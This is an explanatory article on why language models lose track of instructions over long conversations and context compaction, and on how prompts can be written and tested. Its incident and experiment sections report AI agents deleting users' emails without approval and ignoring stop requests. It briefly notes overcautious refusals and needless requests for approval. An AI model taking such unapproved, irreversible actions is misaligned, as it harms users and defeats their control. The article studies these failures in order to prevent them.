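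An instruction's place in the list had no consistent effect, and instructions in the middle generally did no worse than the first or last. In the experiments on facts, by contrast, moving a passage to the middle lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 points. The results may differ because those passages stood among thousands of tokens of other text, whereas the ten short instructions fit into a few hundred tokens directly before the answer. The result is good evidence that the order of a short list matters little, but it doesn't show that a model will reliably follow a rule in the middle of a hundred-page manual.

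Another option is to have the model check its answer afterwards. When Elder and colleagues had Llama write five revisions of its answer and pick the one it judged to follow the most instructions, compliance with ten instructions rose from 66% to 70%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 75%, so part of the difficulty is noticing which instructions an answer has broken.

### Does drift level off?

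Over a conversation, the model's behaviour can gradually move away from its system prompt, which researchers call drift. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that attention to the system prompt was fading.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift doesn't keep growing. In one of their tests, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for increasingly informal changes. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers measured drift by comparing each model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same goal and conversation. This measure, $D_t$, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

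They fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, values above $-a/b$ tend to fall and values below it tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this point, where the change is zero, as the level at which drift settles. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting test, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8.

The formula would give much the same result if there were no drift. Suppose $D$ varies at random around 15, independently from turn to turn. After a turn at 20, the expected change is −5, and after a turn at 10 it is +5. The fitted line then has $a = 15$ and $b = -1$, almost exactly the values for Llama. So the data show that the difference from GPT-4.1 didn't keep growing over these short conversations, but not that anything pulled the models back towards their instructions.

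In the customer test, reminders of the goal on the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average difference by 6 to 12%. Ratings of how well the answers fitted the customer's profile and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Reminders had a less consistent effect in the rewriting test. The estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. That test is also hard to interpret, because a model that becomes more conversational may be following the user's latest request rather than forgetting the original rules.

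### Reminding a model of its persona

Leins and colleagues studied longer conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona description or the earlier conversation.

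The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. One was a short request to remember the persona in the system prompt, and another repeated the full description. For the third, a separate model compared recent behaviour with behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction, such as an instruction to show more of a symptom that had faded. They sent the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved by more than a set amount:

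| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after reminders could begin, which makes the specific corrections look more effective than they were over the whole conversation. They reduced the total fall from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%, which is still by far the best result in the study.

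The content of the reminder mattered more than its timing. Sending reminders when drift was detected had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it took at least as many reminders. The full description worked somewhat better than the short request, as one would expect if part of the difficulty was finding the persona in the system prompt. With the specific corrections, the model also didn't have to work out what the persona implied for its next reply.

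The specific corrections had an unfair advantage, though, because the model that wrote them saw the ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, which were also used to measure success. A correction could therefore raise the score by making the student display a listed symptom, even if this didn't make the portrayal more convincing.

The benefit of the other reminders faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when the model had just received the full description again, and fell by 5.2 points when it hadn't. The system removed each reminder after one reply, so the benefit might last longer if the reminder stayed in the conversation.

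Some of the decline may not be forgetting either. A student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again, so raters who saw only the latest four turns would score her lower.

The ratings were still falling at the end of the conversations, which seems to contradict the idea that drift levels off. Leins and colleagues suggest that the kind of conversation could explain this. An airline agent keeps asking about the booking, which reminds the simulated customer of the goal, but a friend chatting about school gives no such reminder of the persona.

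### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Mittal found that bans held up well within a single answer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports the opposite for long conversations. In 4,416 trials, models investigated a simulated server fault and then wrote a report on it after 5 to 25 turns. On the second turn, they had read a file with eight rules for every response. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for four of the 12 models. These are the changes from turn 5 to turn 25, with 30 trials behind almost every figure:

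| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
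| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The paper's headline result, a fall in compliance from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, is for one rule (no bullet points) in one model (Mistral Large 3). Compliance with most of the other bans stayed above 90%, and Gemma broke none of them. But not every model followed the requirements reliably, since Qwen added the audit tag to fewer than half of its reports at every conversation length.

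The two studies disagree much less when their results are compared rule by rule. Both found that models reliably avoid particular words. The ban that failed most often was on bullet points, which models tend to use in reports. How strongly a rule goes against the model's habits may therefore affect compliance more than whether the rule is a ban. Mittal's result for commas doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since models normally use commas constantly but still avoided them when told to.

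Gamage attributes the decay mainly to dilution of attention, and adding text did make it worse in some cases. Adding the descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban on turn 5 from 60% to 10%. But length can't be the whole cause, because in two other models, similarly long descriptions of monitoring tools did less harm than the cloud-computing ones, or no harm.

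Another explanation, which Gamage acknowledges the experiment can't rule out, is that the models copy their own earlier answers. Every answer that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one to copy. An answer without bullet points is a less distinctive example, and a single answer that breaks the ban gives later answers bullet points to copy. Copying doesn't explain everything, because the audit tag was just as visible and Qwen still often left it out. That result gives some independent support to Mittal's view that actions due at the end of an answer are easy to miss.

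Gamage is most concerned about safety rules, such as never revealing passwords, because they are prohibitions too, but acknowledges not testing any. Developers train models to protect passwords but not to avoid bullet points, so compliance with safety rules might well decay more slowly. Gamage also recommends repeating rules before compliance falls below 50%, which happens at about turn 7 for Qwen and turn 11 for Mistral, according to the figures. The advice is sensible, but none of the three experimental conditions included a repeated rule.

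### Giving the system prompt more attention

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures how a prompt's influence fades when the same text follows different prompts. Xiang gave small models pairs of prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage, and compared the models' internal states along that passage. After $t$ tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of trained models. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to about 6% of its earlier size when the passage becomes a hundred times longer.

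When the models wrote the text themselves, some effects of the prompt lasted much longer. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer identify the prompt's details or genre from the latest text, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. A model that starts in French produces French text, which makes more French likely. The same process could keep "STATUS:" in place, but it can't help preserve a rule that leaves no mark on the text.

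To counter the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and the text so far has $N$, each score increases by

$$s \ln\frac{N}{P}$$

where $s$ sets the strength. The softmax turns this into a multiplication of each token's weight by $(N/P)^s$. For a 30-token prompt in a text of 3,000 tokens, a strength of 0.5 makes the weight ten times as large.

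With this change, the share of long answers that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote entirely in French, as its system prompt required, rose from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to as much as 91%, but with 32 conversations per condition, that is a difference of four, which could easily be due to chance. A constant increase in attention of the same average size did about as well, so the increase doesn't need to grow with the text. An instruction to answer in French is also fairly easy to maintain, because the French already in the answer makes the model more likely to continue in French. Xiang didn't test whether extra attention would preserve a ban on bullet points.

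The extra attention had drawbacks. In a small research model, a strength of 0.5 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.6% on passages unrelated to the prompt. A strength of 1 raised it by 16.1%. When Xiang forced the larger Qwen model to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of answers whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended. The share didn't rise in the later turns of ordinary conversations, where replies could end naturally, although the replies became about 10% shorter. Only someone who runs the model can change its attention scores in this way, so most users can only repeat the instruction.

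## What is left of an instruction when earlier conversation is summarised?

Often nothing is left. If a summary replaces the conversation and omits an instruction, no cue can bring it back because the model no longer has the text. In an experiment from August 2026, an email agent that had to wait for approval deleted nothing before the conversation was summarised, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In a wider test, the share of rules that survived ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the model, its prompt and the kind of conversation. Keeping the rules in a separate list preserved more than 90% of them.

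### How compaction works

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or an email client. Whatever the tools return goes into its prompt, so one long task can fill the context window. Most agent software then compacts the conversation:

1. The software counts the tokens and pauses the task when they reach a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window.
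2. It sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
3. It removes the old messages and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and a request to continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also offers an option that keeps the last few turns word for word.
4. When the new context fills up, the process repeats. The next summary then draws on the previous summary instead of the original messages.

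In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted texts of 100,000 tokens by an average factor of 182, to roughly 550 tokens.

In the experiments on wording, position and interference, the prompt still contained the relevant text even when the model failed to retrieve it. When a summary replaces the earlier conversation, any rule it omits is no longer in the prompt.

Some loss is unavoidable. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remember a growing series of coin tosses, which will eventually exceed any fixed limit on the summary's length. But it also argues that long tasks often don't require keeping the whole history in the context window.

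When a summary drops a rule such as "don't delete anything yet", the prompt that requested the summary is a more likely cause than lack of space, because the rule takes only a few tokens. Anthropic's default prompt, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it, asks for anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings", but doesn't mention rules about what not to do. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) adds that summaries tend to lose exceptions and exact details first, and an instruction to wait is a kind of exception to the main task.

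### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

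This time the agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot, in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later while the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer and kill its processes. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

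Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own interpretation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

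Losing the original instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. They may not have reached the model while it was busy. Other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which works only when "stop" is the whole message, whereas hers contained other words.

When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction not to act without approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so this answer is not evidence that the instruction had survived summarisation.

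### Repeating the incident in an experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the same situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw.

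They ran this 20 times up to the compaction, then continued from each summary with five different messages, such as "Keep going." None of the messages authorised a deletion. This gave 100 sessions, which they then repeated with the rule restated in the first message after the summary:

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule present in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
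| Rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| All summaries, rule restated | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The model deleted no emails in 100 sessions before compaction, but this is weaker evidence than the number of sessions suggests. Each set of five sessions shares a beginning, so there were only 20 separate runs, and a model that deleted emails in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of deleting none in all 20. Similarly, the 25 sessions with the rule in the summary come from only five summaries. The agent was also further through the inbox after compaction, so it may have been closer to deleting something.

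Chen (2026, *Governance Decay*) tested the cause more directly. GLM-5.1, an open model, broke a rule in 60% of trials when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also obeyed the rule in a 5,900-token conversation that had not been summarised, so length wasn't the problem there.

Across seven models and nine tasks, summarising the conversation once raised the share of trials with a rule violation from 0% to 30%. After summarising, the share ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes them more likely to lose rules. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%.

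A model's good record of following rules may come from the summaries it writes. GLM-5.1 broke organisation-specific rules in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Someone who switches to a cheaper model just for the summaries may therefore make a reliable agent break rules much more often.

### Why restating the rule didn't prevent every deletion

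Restating the rule did not bring the deletions back to zero, perhaps partly because a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary presented the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the rule in such a session leaves the wrong task in place, and "Keep going" then looks rather like the approval that the rule requires.

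The failures suggest that the model often had access to the rule but misapplied it. In one session, the model itself wrote something resembling an approval, then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The length of the sessions probably mattered too. The reminder appeared only once, and the agent then had many chances to break the rule. If it broke a restated rule at 0.3% of steps, independently each time, it would break the rule at least once in $1 - 0.997^{50} \approx 14\%$ of 50-step sessions. Chen's trials ended after a single action, which may be why restoring the rule worked perfectly in them. Reminders also had a limited effect in conversations without compaction, as the previous section described.

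### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues also measured the loss more broadly. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added one at a time to the first user message of a long text. The texts were records of agents using tools, records of agents doing online research, and chats. Another model then judged whether the compacted version still contained the rule. These are some of the results:

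| Summary written by | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's, with a heading for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's, with a heading for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline result is that compaction kept 17% of the rules on average. This average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which just keeps the last five turns. Both scored close to zero. The open models that wrote summaries averaged 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, though its texts were more than twice as long.

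The chat scores are probably too pessimistic. Each chat text joined about 128 separate conversations, with the rule in the first. A summary of a few hundred tokens can hardly mention every conversation, let alone a rule from the start of one.

A low survival rate also doesn't mean that the model would have followed the rule if the full text had stayed in place. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. These are the results for the tool-use texts, with gpt-oss-120b writing the summaries from the general prompt:

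| What the model had in its prompt | gpt-oss-120b obeyed | Qwen3-30B obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Full text without the rule | 46.1% | 44.5% |
| Full text with the rule at the start | 65.1% | 45.7% |
| Summary of the text with the rule | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 98.3% | 99.9% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the rule raised compliance by 19 points with the full text and by 12 with the summary, so the summary preserved more than half of an already small benefit. Qwen3 did better with the summary than with the full text, because it hardly used a rule 100,000 tokens back but could use one in a short summary. Summarising is therefore not always worse than leaving an instruction far back in a long conversation. Both methods worked much less well than restating the rule just before it was needed.

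The rules in this test had nothing to do with the surrounding text, which might make them easier to lose, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in real software requests on GitHub. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, but losing them affected the model's behaviour less. With a method that kept only 0.8% of the rules, the model still chose the response that obeyed them 80.2% of the time. Many of these rules probably asked for something the model would have done anyway, or had already shaped the work in the text.

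### What helps a rule survive

Fewer rules are lost when shorter conversations are summarised. In tool-use texts of 10,000 tokens, the survival rate reached about 90%. The summaries hardly grew with the text, so at 100,000 tokens, ten times as much material had to fit into the same few hundred tokens. Summarising sooner might therefore help, but it also means summarising more often, and each new summary is another chance to lose the rule.

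A summary is most likely to keep rules that appear near the end of the text. When gpt-oss-120b used OpenClaw's prompt to summarise tool-use texts, it kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. In texts half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes last. People usually state their rules at the start of a task, where they are most likely to be lost.

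Repeating or emphasising an instruction also helps it survive, up to a point. In the chats, the survival rate rose quickly between one and ten copies, then levelled off at around 30. On tool-use texts, gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules. This rose to 22.0% when "This is an important constraint:" was added, 18.5% with "For the rest of this session", and 24.1% with both.

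Developers can also change the request for a summary. Adding an instruction to preserve every lasting rule raised the survival rate of rules in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. An OpenClaw prompt in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has a heading for rules and requires the exact text of the user's latest unresolved request. Keeping the exact text should protect a condition in that request, such as Yue's if she had asked for nothing else since, but it does less for a rule from several requests earlier.

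### Benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues found that standard tests can fail to show developers when compaction removes important instructions. In October 2026, they reported results for agents on long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch, with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on one of the three benchmarks, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

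Later summaries omitted more of the program-building task's three rules, which were not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt for the summaries had an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

Part of that rise comes from the mix of models. The later averages mostly reflect the GPT models, because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted relatively rarely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Repeated compaction also causes further losses, since nothing restores a rule once a summary has left it out. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

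Scores can stay high because agents save their work in files. After compaction, an agent can open the half-finished program and see what it was building, but the rules usually exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues found the same division in 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions, or about 75% when a second model judged the same summaries. Summaries dropped 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. The sixfold difference is based on fairly small numbers (14 of 39 instructions on how to work, for example), but the gap was large with either model as judge.

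The 81% is also a better guide to everyday coding than the 17% from Wang and colleagues, because descriptions of what to build were the largest group in the real sessions and are the easiest to keep.

It is less clear whether the missing rules led to more violations. In the program-building task, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so compaction can't explain them.

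These results are compatible with the inbox experiment, because losing a rule does harm only if the agent would do what it forbids without the rule. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training. An instruction to wait before tidying an inbox is much more like the email rule, since deleting old newsletters is normally helpful.

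### Storing rules apart from the summary

The most effective remedy in these studies is to keep rules in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and decide whether it contained an instruction meant to last. The software added any such instruction to the list and placed the list after the summary at each compaction. The list contained 90.3% of the rules in chats, 93.7% in tool-use texts and 95.1% in research texts. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

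This probably works because the small model judges one message at a time, rather than having to pick out rules while summarising 100,000 tokens. Placing the rules at the end of the new context also helps. However, the test rules all began with "For the rest of this session", which made them unusually easy to recognise as lasting. A casual "don't action until I tell you to" is harder to classify, since it could apply to one inbox or to everything that follows. The small model's instructions also cover adding rules but not removing them, so an instruction to wait could stay on the list after the user has given the agent permission.

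Chen tested a similar method of copying the rules word for word into the context after every compaction. It brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the models overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the conversation.

Some products already let users store rules this way, but whether the rules survive depends on where they are stored. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in the project's main CLAUDE.md file survive compaction. Instructions in subfolders enter the conversation only when the agent opens a file there, and Anthropic warns that compaction summarises them along with everything else. Chen's results fit this. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were in a preserved system message, but violations rose by 50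 points when the same rules were given as a user's instruction and by 45 points when they were a memory entry within the conversation.

Another approach is to have the model save what it needs. Inspect, a testing framework described in UK AISI's *Compaction*, by default warns a model with a memory tool to save important content before compaction. That still depends on the model recognising the rule as important, which is where the summaries failed. Saving everything doesn't solve the problem either. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a file with the full earlier conversation, the agents' scores didn't improve, and an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search the file for it.

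A user can also read a separate list. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted record that people aren't meant to interpret, so a user can't check whether it contains a particular rule. But a stored rule is still only text in the prompt, and the model can fail to follow it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a check outside the model for any action that must never happen (see the next section).

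## How should prompts be written and tested, and what should not be left to them?

A good prompt uses the document's own words, asks for relevant quotations before the answer, and contains only the current version of each fact and rule. All of this advice has exceptions and drawbacks, so a prompt needs testing on many variations of its task. A short test proves little, because a prompt that works 20 times out of 20 could still fail about 14% of the time. Even a well-tested prompt only makes a behaviour more likely, so if an action must never happen, something outside the model has to prevent it.

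### Quoting before answering

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a test of two techniques: having the model copy out relevant quotes first, and adding worked examples to the prompt. The models are long out of date, but the design is still a useful template:

1. The researchers took a government publication from after the model's training data ended, so Claude was unlikely to know its contents.
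2. They split it into sections and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each, with four options per question.
3. They gave Claude Instant 1.2, the smaller of two models, each question with only the section it came from. They discarded the 10% or so that it got wrong.
4. For each remaining question, they joined random sections into a document of roughly 70,000 or 95,000 tokens, with the relevant section at the start, in the middle or at the end.

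The experiment compared four prompts. The first contained only the question. The second added two general-knowledge questions with answers, such as one about the boiling point of water. The third added two answered questions about other parts of the same document, and the fourth added five. Each prompt was tested with and without an instruction to collect quotes first, which made 48 conditions across the positions and lengths.

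Quoting helped Claude Instant in every direct comparison. Examples about the same document also helped, and five helped more than two. General-knowledge examples seemed to make no difference, so showing the model what a multiple-choice answer looks like was apparently not enough. The techniques sometimes lowered accuracy when the relevant section came last, possibly because the examples separated that section from the answer.

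For the stronger Claude 2, Anthropic compared only the plain question with the best combination of techniques. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.1%, a 36% reduction in errors. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the quotes from that of the examples. It is also hard to distinguish a 2.2-point gap from chance without about 750 questions per prompt, or somewhat fewer if both prompts get the same questions.

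Anthropic still recommends having the model quote relevant passages from long documents before it answers. The benefit may now be smaller, because newer models copy a good deal of the prompt into their reasoning anyway. Quoting also takes extra time and tokens, and it works poorly for some questions. If a user asks what a contract leaves out, there is no sentence to quote. If a document contains both an old and a new price, the model can quote the old one accurately and still give the wrong answer.

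An older Anthropic page, *Long context window tips*, went further, advising that Claude answer only if it found relevant quotes. This should reduce invented answers but could produce needless refusals like those of Claude 2.1. A safeguard with fewer drawbacks is to have software check that each quotation appears word for word in the document, which catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones.

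### Using the document's own words

The best evidence for this advice is the NoLiMa test, in which models often missed a passage in a long text if the question didn't repeat the passage's key phrase. In short texts, a loose match in wording is often enough.

The main weakness of using the document's own terms in a question is that people often don't know them. They can list several likely terms, or first ask the model which terms the document uses for the topic and then put those in the question. But every added term can also match the wrong passage. "Notice" may appear on every page of a contract, so "60 days' notice to end the tenancy" is a better cue than "notice" alone.

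Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends rephrasing a prompt that doesn't give the expected result. That is reasonable for style but risky for facts, because someone who keeps rephrasing until the answer looks right may be selecting the answer they already believed. If two wordings of a factual question produce different answers, it is safer to check the document.

Matching words also don't guarantee that a model will use a passage that contradicts its training. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a model told that crabs have never existed may fall back on what it learned in training. Google suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth and not to use its own knowledge or common sense. A model that followed this strictly could not use the fact that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden to work out that someone who lives next to it has been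 to the city. The same guide warns that a broad "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic, so the prompt should specify which inferences are allowed.

### Restating rules near the point of use

Earlier experiments found that reminders help, but by widely varying amounts. *DIAL* (October 2026), a study of how strongly models follow instructions, tested reminders further. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had to work a given concept, such as superhero stories, into ten successive answers. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept.

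When only the first message contained the instruction, the average score fell from 1.44 in the first answer to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. When every message repeated it, the tenth answer still scored 1.27. The length of the conversation is unlikely to explain such a sharp fall after one answer. The model may have interpreted the instruction as applying only to the first request. If so, repeating it helped partly by making clear that it applied to later requests too.

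Repetition can also make a model apply a rule too widely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to state each instruction once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for harmless actions. OpenAI also reports, in figures it calls directional, that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. These gains may not come only from removing repetition, because OpenAI's general advice on leaner prompts also covers removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions.

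The two kinds of advice are compatible if we distinguish where a rule is repeated. Stating it three times in one system prompt mostly adds emphasis, but repeating it after 50,000 tokens of work puts it back near the place where the model has to apply it. For very long conversations, Anthropic suggests putting reminders in the user's messages.

Google gives conflicting advice about where in a prompt to put rules. *Prompt design strategies* recommends putting essential constraints and format requirements in the system prompt or at the very beginning of the user's prompt. The *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that in complex requests the model may drop bans, format rules and word limits that come too early, and recommends putting them last. Google gives no figures for either recommendation, so developers have to test both placements.

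Developers may also need to test again when they change models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, one of the company's main interfaces now adds instructions from a separate field after the rest of the input, starting with the GPT-6.2 models. Changing only the model's name could therefore change where the instructions appear in the input.

### Removing rival versions and shortening the input

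Telling a model to ignore outdated values barely helped in Wang and Sun's experiments, so it is better to leave those values out of the prompt, although the model then can't answer questions about the history. If the old versions have to stay, a label such as "superseded on 4 March" should give the model a way to tell the versions apart, but none of the experiments described so far tested such labels.

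Deleting text in the middle of a conversation with GPT-6.2 can lower the quality of the model's answers and make it repeat work, because OpenAI's service discards the model's saved reasoning after an edit to earlier messages. It is therefore better to remove competing information before the conversation starts, or to begin a new one with a clean set of facts.

Shortening the input helps most when it removes near-matches. In the first section's illustration, ten near-matches left the relevant token with 21% of the attention. Cutting 90% of the unrelated text would barely change that share, but removing the near-matches would raise it to 92%.

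Google's *Long context* advises leaving out tokens the model doesn't need but supplying all the relevant information at the start. However, people often can't tell what is relevant until they know the answer. A search tool may miss the right passage or add misleading ones, and a summary may omit a rule. When a document fits easily in the context window and the question is simple, sending all of it may be less risky.

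Asking for fewer things at once also makes the task easier. Google reports about 99% accuracy for retrieving a single item and lower accuracy for several, so someone who needs 100 items with that accuracy would probably have to send 100 requests. Even then, if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 right is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$.

### Current guidance compared

Advice about prompts can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help, and that this can make newer models' answers worse. Anthropic warns that a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often.

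The companies agree on some points and differ on others:

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Use relevant and varied ones, especially to set format and tone | Keep those that express a requirement or fix a measured weakness | Always include a few, but not so many that the model copies them too closely |
| Wording of rules | Say what to do rather than what to avoid, and give the reason | Keep "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions | Be direct, and avoid persuasive language |
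| Testing | Check a technique again before using it on another model | Remove one group of instructions at a time and repeat the tests | Try different wordings and orders |

Most of this guidance is published without experiments to support it, and each company writes about its own models. It is a good source of things to try, but it can't replace a test on the developer's own task.

### Testing a prompt

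A useful test varies the conditions that changed recall in the experiments:

- the wording of the question and of the fact itself
- the position of the relevant text
- the length of the whole input
- the number of older or similar passages that compete with it

Suppose a company wants a model to find notice periods in contracts. Three prompt wordings, three positions for the notice period, three input lengths, and versions with and without an outdated clause make $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$ combinations. Each combination should be tested with several different facts, because Machlab and Battle got very different scores from GPT-4 Turbo by changing only the fact it had to recall.

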